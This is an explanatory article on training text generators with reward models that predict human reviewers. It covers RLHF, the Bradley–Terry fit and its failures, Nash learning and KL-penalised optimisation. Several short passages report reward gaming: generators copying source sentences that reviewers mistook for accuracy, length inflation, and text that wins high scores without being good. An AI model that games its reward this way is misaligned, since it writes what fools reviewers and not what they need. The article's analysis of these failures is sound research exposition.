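# Training Text Generators on a Model of Their Human Reviewers

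## Training text on a prediction of what its reviewer will say

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by picking one small piece at a time. The user's text is the prompt, and the model's text is the response. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, much of it from the internet. They then try to train it to write responses that suit its readers. One common method uses a second model to predict how a human reviewer would judge each response. This prediction is used as the reward, a number that the language model is trained to increase.

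The generator is the model that writes the text, and the reviewer model predicts what a human reviewer will say about it. The most common kind of reviewer model, the reward model, gives its prediction as a single score. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. Some related methods don't use a separate reward model, and others learn from written criticism or from a reviewer's corrections.

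### Why a model stands in for the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer asks for a three-sentence summary of a city budget report. Draft A is short but omits the cost, while Draft B includes the cost but is five sentences long. A program can count the sentences and search for the cost figure, but it cannot determine which draft is better, because that depends on whether this reviewer minds the missing figure more than the two extra sentences.

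Developers have good reason to let a program judge a generator's output when a program can do so. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, gives two examples: checking that a mathematical answer matches the correct one and that software passes its tests. Such a check returns the same score every time, uses almost no resources, and has fewer flaws for a generator to exploit than a learned approximation does. The book recommends making a task checkable if at all possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't.

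Researchers in translation and summarisation long compromised by using formulas that count the words a generated text shares with a human-written reference. These formulas often match human judgement poorly. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, attributes this partly to the many ways the same content can be worded. A budget summary could also share nearly all its words with the reference and still get the sum wrong.

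The remaining option is to have people judge the text, but there are not enough of them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had their generator produce two million responses in a training run, but used only 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation and as few as 5,000 for simpler tasks. At a minute each, one reader would need nearly seventeen working years to read two million responses, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100 million generated attempts in four weeks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive". They instead collected human judgements on less than 1% of what the system did and used a model to predict the rest.

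### The loop

1. The generator writes two or more responses to each prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who worked on summaries of Reddit posts, also mixed in human-written summaries and the output of other models.
2. Reviewers compare the responses. In the budget case the reviewer might pick draft B, because a summary without the cost is of no use to her. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind.
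3. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, usually starting from a copy of a language model. They adjust it until it tends to give the chosen response the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule that turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice, connects the scores to the choices.
4. The generator writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. No reviewer takes part. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran this step on 31,000 prompts without a single human label.
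5. People review what the updated generator writes. Their verdicts test whether the training worked, and they can also supply the comparisons for another round.

The last step matters because the reward model learned from text that the generator no longer writes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, each time with comparisons of newer output. On Reddit summaries, reviewers preferred the resulting generator 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. On simpler style tasks, the newer comparisons made little difference.

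Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identify two approximations in the loop. The first is converting choices between pairs into scores for single responses, which loses some of the information in the comparison. The second is using a reward model fitted to a limited sample to score responses unlike any in that sample. New reviews help the model score unfamiliar responses, but they don't recover the information lost in the conversion.

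Even the human test has a weakness when the same people label the training data and judge the results. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because a good result shows that the generator has learned to satisfy those reviewers, which may not be the same as writing good text.

### Imitation, and where it falls short

Stiennon and colleagues gave several reasons why it is not enough to train the generator to make good human-written responses more probable. Imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as writing the wrong sum, from trivial differences, such as writing "spending" where the human wrote "expenditure". It also rewards the generator for reproducing weak examples. In their measurements, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on predicted preferences, beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons.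 A generator ten times its size, trained by imitation alone, did so in 43%.

Part of that advantage came from the preference-trained generators writing longer summaries. Correcting for length removed about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters, the larger size that the team tested.

Imitation is also limited because, as Christiano and colleagues note, people can often tell good performance from bad without being able to produce it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds that a system trained purely by imitation cannot do much better than the humans it copies. Imitation is still useful as a first stage. Ouyang and colleagues began with it, on about 13,000 prompts, so that the generator already followed instructions tolerably before anyone compared its responses.

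### What "the reviewer's expectations" can mean

The phrase "training a generator to meet its reviewer's expectations" is a natural description of this method, but an ambiguous one. "Expectations" can refer to the judgement that a model predicts the reviewer will give, for instance a 70% chance that she chooses draft B. Strictly speaking, that expectation is the model's, not the reviewer's. Christiano and colleagues describe their reward function this way, as a "preference-predictor".

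The phrase can also refer to the text that the reviewer wanted to see. In the budget case, she wanted three sentences that included the cost. Neither draft fits that description, and her choice of B doesn't show what she wanted. To find out, someone has to ask her for a correction or a rewrite. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers asked people what a chatbot should have said.

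Or it can refer to what the reviewer believes about the generator or its output. If she assumes that any figure in a fluent summary comes from the report, she will choose B whether or not the figure is right. Something similar probably happened to Ziegler and colleagues. Their generator learned to summarise by copying whole sentences, and they suspected that some reviewers were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the copying partly to the instructions. The researchers had asked reviewers only to ensure accuracy, the reviewers preferred copied sentences, and so the models learned to copy.

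A reward model can therefore correctly predict that the reviewer will choose draft B even when B contains a false figure and isn't the summary she asked for. High accuracy at predicting judgements doesn't establish that a draft is true or that it meets the reviewer's request.

### Forms of the discrepancy

The mismatch that drives training also comes in several forms, and they do not all correct the same model.

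| Form | In the budget example | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between scores | The reward model gives B 1.2 and A 0.5 | The generator, towards responses like B |
| Wrong prediction of a choice | The reward model favours B, but the reviewer picks A | The reward model |
| Written complaint | "You left out the cost" | The generator, through a revised draft |
| Edit | The reviewer cuts B to three sentences | The generator, through the two versions |
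| Result above or below a baseline | B scores higher than the average human-written summary | The generator, towards responses like B |

A wrong prediction differs from the other cases because the fault lies in the reward model. If the generator writes a good summary and the reward model gives it a low score, the reward model needs fixing.

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so researchers have to choose a baseline. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that a summary is predicted to be better than the typical human one. Ziegler and colleagues set zero at the average score of the untrained generator's output. The same draft could score above zero with one baseline and below zero with the other.

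Complaints carry more information than choices, but the generator has to be able to use that information. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the model receives a comment on its draft and writes several revisions. A scoring function selects the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the model trains on that revision. The ability to use feedback depended heavily on model size in a preliminary test, in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of the language model GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

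Comparisons remain popular because people find them easy. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

### From roast pork to chatbots

The statistics behind the method came partly from work on food tasting. Bradley (1982) recalled in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest began with sensory tests, which have no natural measuring scale and tire the tasters. In an example from his 1952 paper with Terry, two people compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One chose the first diet in one of ten tastings, and the other chose it in seven of ten. Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in the 1920s, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) treats the 1952 version as an independent rediscovery.

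In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used a model of human reviewers to train deep neural networks. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Most tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of the contractors' time, and none of the tasks involved text.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model. After 5,000 comparisons, reviewers preferred the trained model's passages in a requested style to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well because the model copied sentences from the source text.

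A year later Stiennon and colleagues supervised their reviewers much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Reviewers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from writing summaries to following many kinds of instructions. They trained InstructGPT with labels from 40 contractors, and reviewers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They cautioned that the training fitted the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to "human values" at large. The release of ChatGPT then made RLHF famous.

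### Beside rewards that a program can check

By 2026, RLHF is one of several stages of post-training. Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), divides post-training into instruction tuning on examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. Lambert writes that preference tuning mostly concerns style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

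Some developers do reinforcement learning without a reviewer model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator trained at that stage only on prompts whose answers a program could check unambiguously. This let its developers avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Developers can do this only if they can choose the prompts. A developer who wants good budget summaries could use a program to enforce the sentence limit, but would still need to estimate how readers weigh brevity against completeness.

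*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, combines a learned reward with a simple rule. A publicly available reward model scores the generator's responses, and a penalty grows with their length. The developers took prompts from a public collection of human preferences but ignored the choices recorded in it. The recipe in effect relied on reviews already done elsewhere, on other models' text.

Another approach replaces the single learned score with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a judge (a language model prompted to evaluate text) checks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that using reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks in this way depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Still, in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a generator trained on comparisons between responses, without any human preference data, produced creative writing that people preferred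 to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, found that off-the-shelf judges, and even generated rubrics, systematically undervalued expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, so it derives a reward from expert texts instead. Both results can hold, because a judge may rank a generator's drafts sensibly enough to improve on the original model and still undervalue expert writing.

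## Turning comparisons into a score

Training the generator requires a numerical score for each response, but a reviewer who compares two responses only says which is better. The reward model has to learn to estimate the scores from many such comparisons.

### Why reviewers compare

Developers could ask reviewers to rate each response, but people use rating scales differently. One reviewer might give a decent budget summary 4 out of 5, while a stricter colleague gives it 3. Averaging their ratings mixes differences between texts with differences between reviewers. If both reviewers instead choose the better of two summaries, their strictness no longer matters.

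Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in two ways, by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each. For text, *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) recommends relative judgements, citing similar findings in other fields.

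Comparisons have drawbacks too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tested language models as evaluators, found that viewing responses side by side amplifies unimportant differences in tone or style. The choice of procedure can even reverse a verdict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses both one at a time and in pairs, and the two orderings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. This is probably because annotators attend to different qualities when they see a second response.

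A comparison also doesn't show whether either text is any good. Picking the better of two useless summaries leaves the same record as picking the better of two excellent ones.

### The reward model's input and output

Each training record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model reads the prompt with one response and gives that response a score, which is a single number. In the usual design, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. They usually read that number at the final token (the last small piece of text), because by then the model has processed the whole response.

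The model scores the two responses separately, and only the training formula combines the scores. Scoring a new response later therefore takes one pass through the model and needs no second response for comparison. No record contains a correct score, so the scores can be any numbers whose differences predict which response reviewers choose.

### From two scores to a prediction

The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

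P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, or sigmoid, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. In the earlier budget example, the reward model scored A at 0.5 and B at 1.2. The gap is −0.7, so the predicted probability that the reviewer picks A is 0.33.

Training needs a penalty for bad predictions. The standard one is the negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's actual choice:

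Loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The penalty rises steeply when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong choice.

| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance of A | Loss if the reviewer picks A | Loss if the reviewer picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.33 | 1.103 | 0.403 |
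| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 2.127 |

To see how training changes the scores, write p for the predicted chance of A, and let c be 1 if the reviewer picks A and 0 if she picks B. The loss for one label is then −c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p). When the gap changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). The chain rule gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the gap:

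−c(1 − p) + (1 − c)p = p − c

The gradient with respect to the gap is the predicted probability p that the reviewer picks A, minus the observed choice (1 for A, 0 for B). It is therefore the error in predicting the reviewer, and training moves the gap in the opposite direction. If p is 0.33 and the reviewer picks A, the error is −0.67 and the gap shifts strongly towards A. If the reviewer picks B, the error is 0.33 and the gap shifts less, towards B.

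A real reward model computes all its scores from the same millions or billions of parameters, and training adjusts those parameters to reduce the error. Correcting draft A's score therefore also shifts the scores of similar texts, which is how the model learns to predict reviewers' choices between texts they have not compared.

### Five reviewers and two drafts

Suppose the reward model starts with equal scores for drafts A and B. It predicts a 0.5 probability that a reviewer will choose A, so the loss on each label is ln 2, or about 0.693, whichever draft the reviewer picks. If three of five reviewers choose A, their labels each contribute an error of −0.5, and the other two each contribute +0.5. The errors sum to −0.5, so training raises A's score relative to B's.

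The errors cancel when the predicted probability matches the observed share, 3/5, so the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The average loss is then 0.673, barely lower than the 0.693 at the start. The remaining loss comes from disagreement among the reviewers, so no pair of scores can remove it. If all five had chosen A, there would be no best-fitting gap, because widening the gap would always lower the loss further.

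Only the difference between two responses' scores matters. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit these choices exactly as well as 10.405 and 10, because adding a constant to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, because reviewers only compare responses to the same prompt. So if a budget summary scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the summary isn't necessarily better, and neither is necessarily good. A developer who wants to discard every response below some standard can't set the cut-off from the scores alone.

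### Where the assumptions fail

The formula rests on several assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as often violated in practice.

A single scalar quality is assumed to explain every choice. In the budget case, completeness conflicts with brevity, so the score has to reflect how many extra sentences are as bad as one missing figure. A finance director and a journalist would weigh these differently, and one score can't represent both their preferences.

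The probability must also depend only on the difference in scores. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one corrects a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone will choose the corrected version, say 95%, which requires a gap of about 3. If reviewers split evenly between the uncorrected version and a very different third summary, the formula predicts that the corrected version will also beat the third summary 95% of the time, even though fixing one word would hardly change anyone's mind. Pairs like the first two summaries occur in practice because developers sometimes create a chosen response by editing a rejected one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) singles out such pairs as a case where Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model.

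Transitivity means that if reviewers prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Suppose a reviewer compares summaries of three, four and five sentences, each more detailed than the last. She might accept one extra sentence for the added detail, but not two. She would then prefer five sentences to four, four to three, and three to five. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Raheja and Pochhi say such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

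The loss treats each label as independent evidence. If one reviewer dislikes tables and labels 200 pairs, that single opinion can count 200 times. Habits that reviewers share don't average out either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two human-feedback datasets was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These annotators were judging harm rather than choosing between drafts, but a shared skew would distort comparisons in the same way.

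Finally, Bradley–Terry assumes that the same quality gap is equally easy to see in every pair. *Compare without Despair* (2024) reports that people comparing summaries were more consistent when two models' outputs were easier to tell apart. This fits Bradley–Terry if outputs that are easier to tell apart also differ more in quality, but they may not. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates pairs that are hard because the texts are close in quality from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, reviewers may split 50–50 because they miss a false budget figure, even if the error matters a great deal. Bradley–Terry would infer a small quality gap in both kinds of pair.

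Xing represents this by multiplying the true quality difference by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair, then adding a term for defaults such as a preference for familiar formats. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which text is better, so more labels are a poor substitute for attention. Choices alone also can't separate quality, attention and defaults, because many combinations of the three produce the same choice frequencies.

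### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Training will produce scores whether or not the assumptions hold. Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the reviewers' actual choice frequencies, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which texts developers chose to compare.

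An example from Xing shows how bad the compromise can be. Suppose text A is truly the best, B is second and C is worst. A's merits are hard to spot, so reviewers choose it over B only 60% of the time and over C only 60% of the time. B's advantage over C is obvious, so they choose B 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C by such a large margin. If the comparisons between B and C are removed, the same procedure puts A first.

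More data doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues trained scoring models on artificial choices that violated the Bradley–Terry rule. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the choices obeyed the rule. The scores converged to the values the theorem predicted.

They also found that the rule holds exactly when the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response from another, each drawn independently for the same prompt. The score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce the text than the second. Developers can arrange this by pairing a strong generator's output with a weak one's. But a perfect fit to such data may only show that the reward model can tell the two generators apart.

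Another distortion is that the scores can fail to reflect how much reviewers care. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on information the model doesn't have. If developers draw the pairs uniformly, the fitted scores rank texts by their average chance of winning a comparison, known as the Borda count, rather than by their average value to reviewers. If 60% of readers slightly prefer the summary without the cost and the other 40% find it useless, that summary wins the comparison even though it does more harm than good overall.

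A high chance of winning a comparison also doesn't mean that an answer is likely to be true. Shi and colleagues took a language model that accurately predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot's push and trained it on comparisons from a truthful automatic judge. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases. The judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what happened, so an impossible outcome could win.

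### Testing whether choices are transitive

People don't always repeat their choices, so researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, distinguishes weak, moderate and strong versions. Suppose reviewers choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Under weak transitivity, they must choose A over C at least 50% of the time. Moderate transitivity raises the minimum to 70%, and strong transitivity to 80%. Bradley–Terry is stricter still. It multiplies the odds, 7/3 by 4, which fixes the rate at about 90%, so choices can satisfy even strong transitivity without fitting the formula.

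Individual people do fairly well on these tests. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between works of art, brands and gambles, though not texts, with 15 repetitions of each pair. Most participants' choices, including those of everyone with ventromedial frontal damage, were consistent with a probabilistic form of transitivity.

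A group's preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. If three reviewers rank the drafts ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three drafts the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. After Xing excluded ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, with an estimated 0.0013 bits of information lost per comparison after correction for noise. Xing scored whole models, not individual answers, and pooled votes from different people and prompts, which can itself create cycles.

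The clearest rejections of transitivity come from language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Nearly every combination of model and task violated strong transitivity by more than chance would allow, and the violations persisted when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. No single ordering with independent noise could explain them, and a mixture of several orderings often predicted the models' choices better.

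Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture to existing human choices about the moral dilemmas. One ordering, which protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of comparisons, and another, which favoured high-status people, accounted for 26%. They didn't run the transitivity test on people.

Language models used as judges also produce cycles. Chawla and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which such cycles made rankings depend on the choice of baseline. This finding matters to developers who replace human reviewers with model judges, but it doesn't measure how often human reviewers contradict themselves.

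On this evidence, cycles are probably not the main weakness of scores fitted to human choices. Unequal attention and shared habits are more worrying, partly because a test for cycles can miss them. As Xing notes, a consistent preference for concise answers fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly but can still give a worse answer a higher score than a better one.

### Predicting more than one number

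Several alternatives relax some of these assumptions, but each has a drawback. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that A wins is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. On a three-step scale, suppose A has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of being bad, normal and good, while B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then A wins 55% of the time, B wins 16%, and the rest are ties. A distribution with two peaks can indicate that reviewers disagree, which a single number can't do. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response's distribution has the same fixed shape and only its position varies.

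To give the ratings an absolute meaning, annotators must also label at least some of the training responses as good, normal or bad, which adds to their work. The labels hardly changed accuracy, with the 32-billion-parameter version averaging 68.9% across three benchmarks with them and 68.5% without. Their main benefit is a scale on which a high score is supposed to mean a good text.

Zhao and colleagues anchored their scale to expert ratings of paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on. With these anchors, two ways of converting comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them. The anchors required a second round of judging.

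*ResponseRank* (2025) estimates the strength of a reviewer's preference from information that developers can record anyway, such as how quickly the reviewer chose. It assumes that quicker choices signal stronger preferences, so it would wrongly count a careless reviewer's quick choices as strong preferences.

### Ranking three or more texts

Reviewers can also rank several responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, each from the texts that remain. For three texts:

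P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

With equal scores this gives 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, for each of the six possible orders.

Rankings can reveal groups of reviewers that don't show up in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the reviewers rank three drafts ABC and the other half rank them CBA. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because only two of the six possible orders ever appear when reviewers are split this way. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that when there are different types of reviewer, pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

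Plackett–Luce still gives each text one score, so applying it to such data doesn't by itself separate the groups. Reviewers also have to read and remember more text for each judgement. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes a less demanding compromise, best–worst scaling, in which people pick only the best and worst items in a set.

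### Preference models and Nash learning

A more radical option is to stop scoring texts individually. A general preference model reads two responses together and predicts which one a reviewer will choose. It can represent cycles because its predictions don't have to come from separate scores. However, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank responses grows with the square of their number. Ranking 16 responses by comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while a reward model would compute 16 scores.

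If reviewers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no best response to aim for. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore look instead for a generator whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, to those of any other generator. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

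Their example has three responses and three types of reader. The first type always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second 1 to 3, and the third 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. Suppose the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of readers. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives response 1 a slightly higher score than the others, so a generator that only maximises the score always writes response 1. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the generator switches entirely to response 2. Under the Nash solution, the generator instead writes responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, and these probabilities change only gradually as the readership changes.

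Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with a diverse readership, which is a value judgement as well as a mathematical result. Someone who asks for one budget summary gets one draw from the mixture, and it may not suit her.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has the generator compete against a blend of itself and the reference model, which is the generator as it was before preference training. Each writes a response, and the generator's reward is its chance of winning, as estimated by the preference model. Munos and colleagues proved that the method converges in a simplified setting without a neural network. They then tried it on summarisation. The language model PaLM 2 Large, acting as judge, chose the summaries of one Nash-trained version over those of a conventionally trained generator 59.8% of the time. The researchers cautioned that this didn't show Nash training was better,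 because the two approaches relied on different learned models and they hadn't tuned the settings.

Besides handling cycles, a preference model should need less relearning between rounds than a reward model, because it is given both texts to compare. A reward score implicitly compares a text with the others in the training data, so its meaning shifts when the generator starts writing differently. With limited data, though, a preference model can also fail on unfamiliar text. Training requires an opponent's response as well as the generator's own, and some earlier algorithms also had to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) set out to remove that nested problem in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*.

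Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of hidden differences. Xing points out that a general preference model can learn the observed choices, including cycles, without showing what reviewers would have chosen after careful study.

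## Using the score to change the generator

A reward model only scores text, so developers still need a way to use the scores to change what the generator writes. The obvious way is to train the generator to score as high as it can. In the five-reviewer example, where draft A scores 0.405 more than draft B, a generator trained like this would write A every time. If some garbled text scored higher still, it would write that instead. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before preference training, because that model at least writes fluently.

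### Reward minus a penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes response y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model does. Training tries to maximise:

Expected r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the generator's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the generator produces more text that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of divergence subtracts from the average score.

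Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, A scores 0.405 and B scores 0. Always writing A raises the expected score from about 0.20 to 0.405, but the divergence is then ln 2, or 0.693. With β at 1, the objective is −0.288, which is worse than the 0.20 from not training. Writing A 60% of the time gives an expected score of 0.243 and a penalty of 0.020, so the objective is 0.223, which is better than both.

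The penalty also preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi note that without it, the best strategy is to give all the probability to the single highest-scoring response. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Values from different projects, such as 0.04 and 0.1, therefore can't be compared directly.

### The generator that maximises the objective

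The best generator has an exact formula. Written out as sums over all possible responses, the objective is:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives:

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The quantity π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

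The objective then becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on the generator being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The best generator's probability for each text is therefore the reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For the two drafts, the odds of writing A are the reference odds multiplied by e^(0.405/β).

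| β | Chance of A if the reference model writes it 50% of the time | Chance of A if the reference model writes it 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 26% |
| 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 95% |

At β = 1, with a reference model that has no preference, the generator reproduces the reviewers' three-to-two split, because the score gap is the logarithm of the reviewers' odds. At β = 0.1, the same split leads the generator to write the majority's choice almost every time, so it rarely writes what the minority prefers. In the last column, most reviewers prefer A, but at β = 1 the generator still writes B twice as often as A, because the reference model started out favouring B.

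This kind of training reweights the texts the reference model could already write. If the reference model gives a text zero probability, its probability stays zero, however high its score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies every term and Z by the same factor.

Developers can't compute the answer directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 responses of ten tokens alone. The practical methods all avoid computing that sum.

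### Best-of-n selection

The simplest method leaves the generator unchanged. The generator writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If A scores higher than B and the generator is equally likely to write either, the user gets B only when all n responses are B, so the chance of getting A is 1 − (1/2)^n. That is 75% for two responses and 98.4% for six, which is close to the result of training at β = 0.1.

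Unlike the other method, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so A would win just as often if its lead were 0.001. It also requires generating and scoring n responses for every request, for as long as the system is in use.

A developer can instead do that extra computation during training, by teaching the generator to imitate its own selected responses. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, on mathematics problems. They kept only the generator's correct answers and trained it on those. This method treats every kept answer as equally good and doesn't use the discarded ones.

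### Policy gradients and PPO

Policy-gradient methods train the generator on bad responses as well as good ones. The generator writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes each token in it more or less probable. The direction and size of the change depend on the advantage, which is the score minus an estimate of the generator's average score on that prompt.

Subtracting the average score makes learning less noisy. Suppose the reward model gives A 10.405 and B 10, which fits the reviewers' choices equally well. Without the subtraction, each time the generator wrote B, training would push it towards B with a strength of 10. Pushes towards A would be slightly larger, so the generator would learn to favour A over a great many samples, but learning would be very noisy. Subtracting the average leaves about +0.20 for A and −0.20 for B. The average direction of training stays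 the same, because a constant push towards whatever the generator writes cancels out across its responses.

The "expected" score is a prediction of the reward model's output, which is itself a prediction of the reviewer's judgment. A positive advantage means that a response scored better than the generator's usual attempt, but reviewers may still dislike it.

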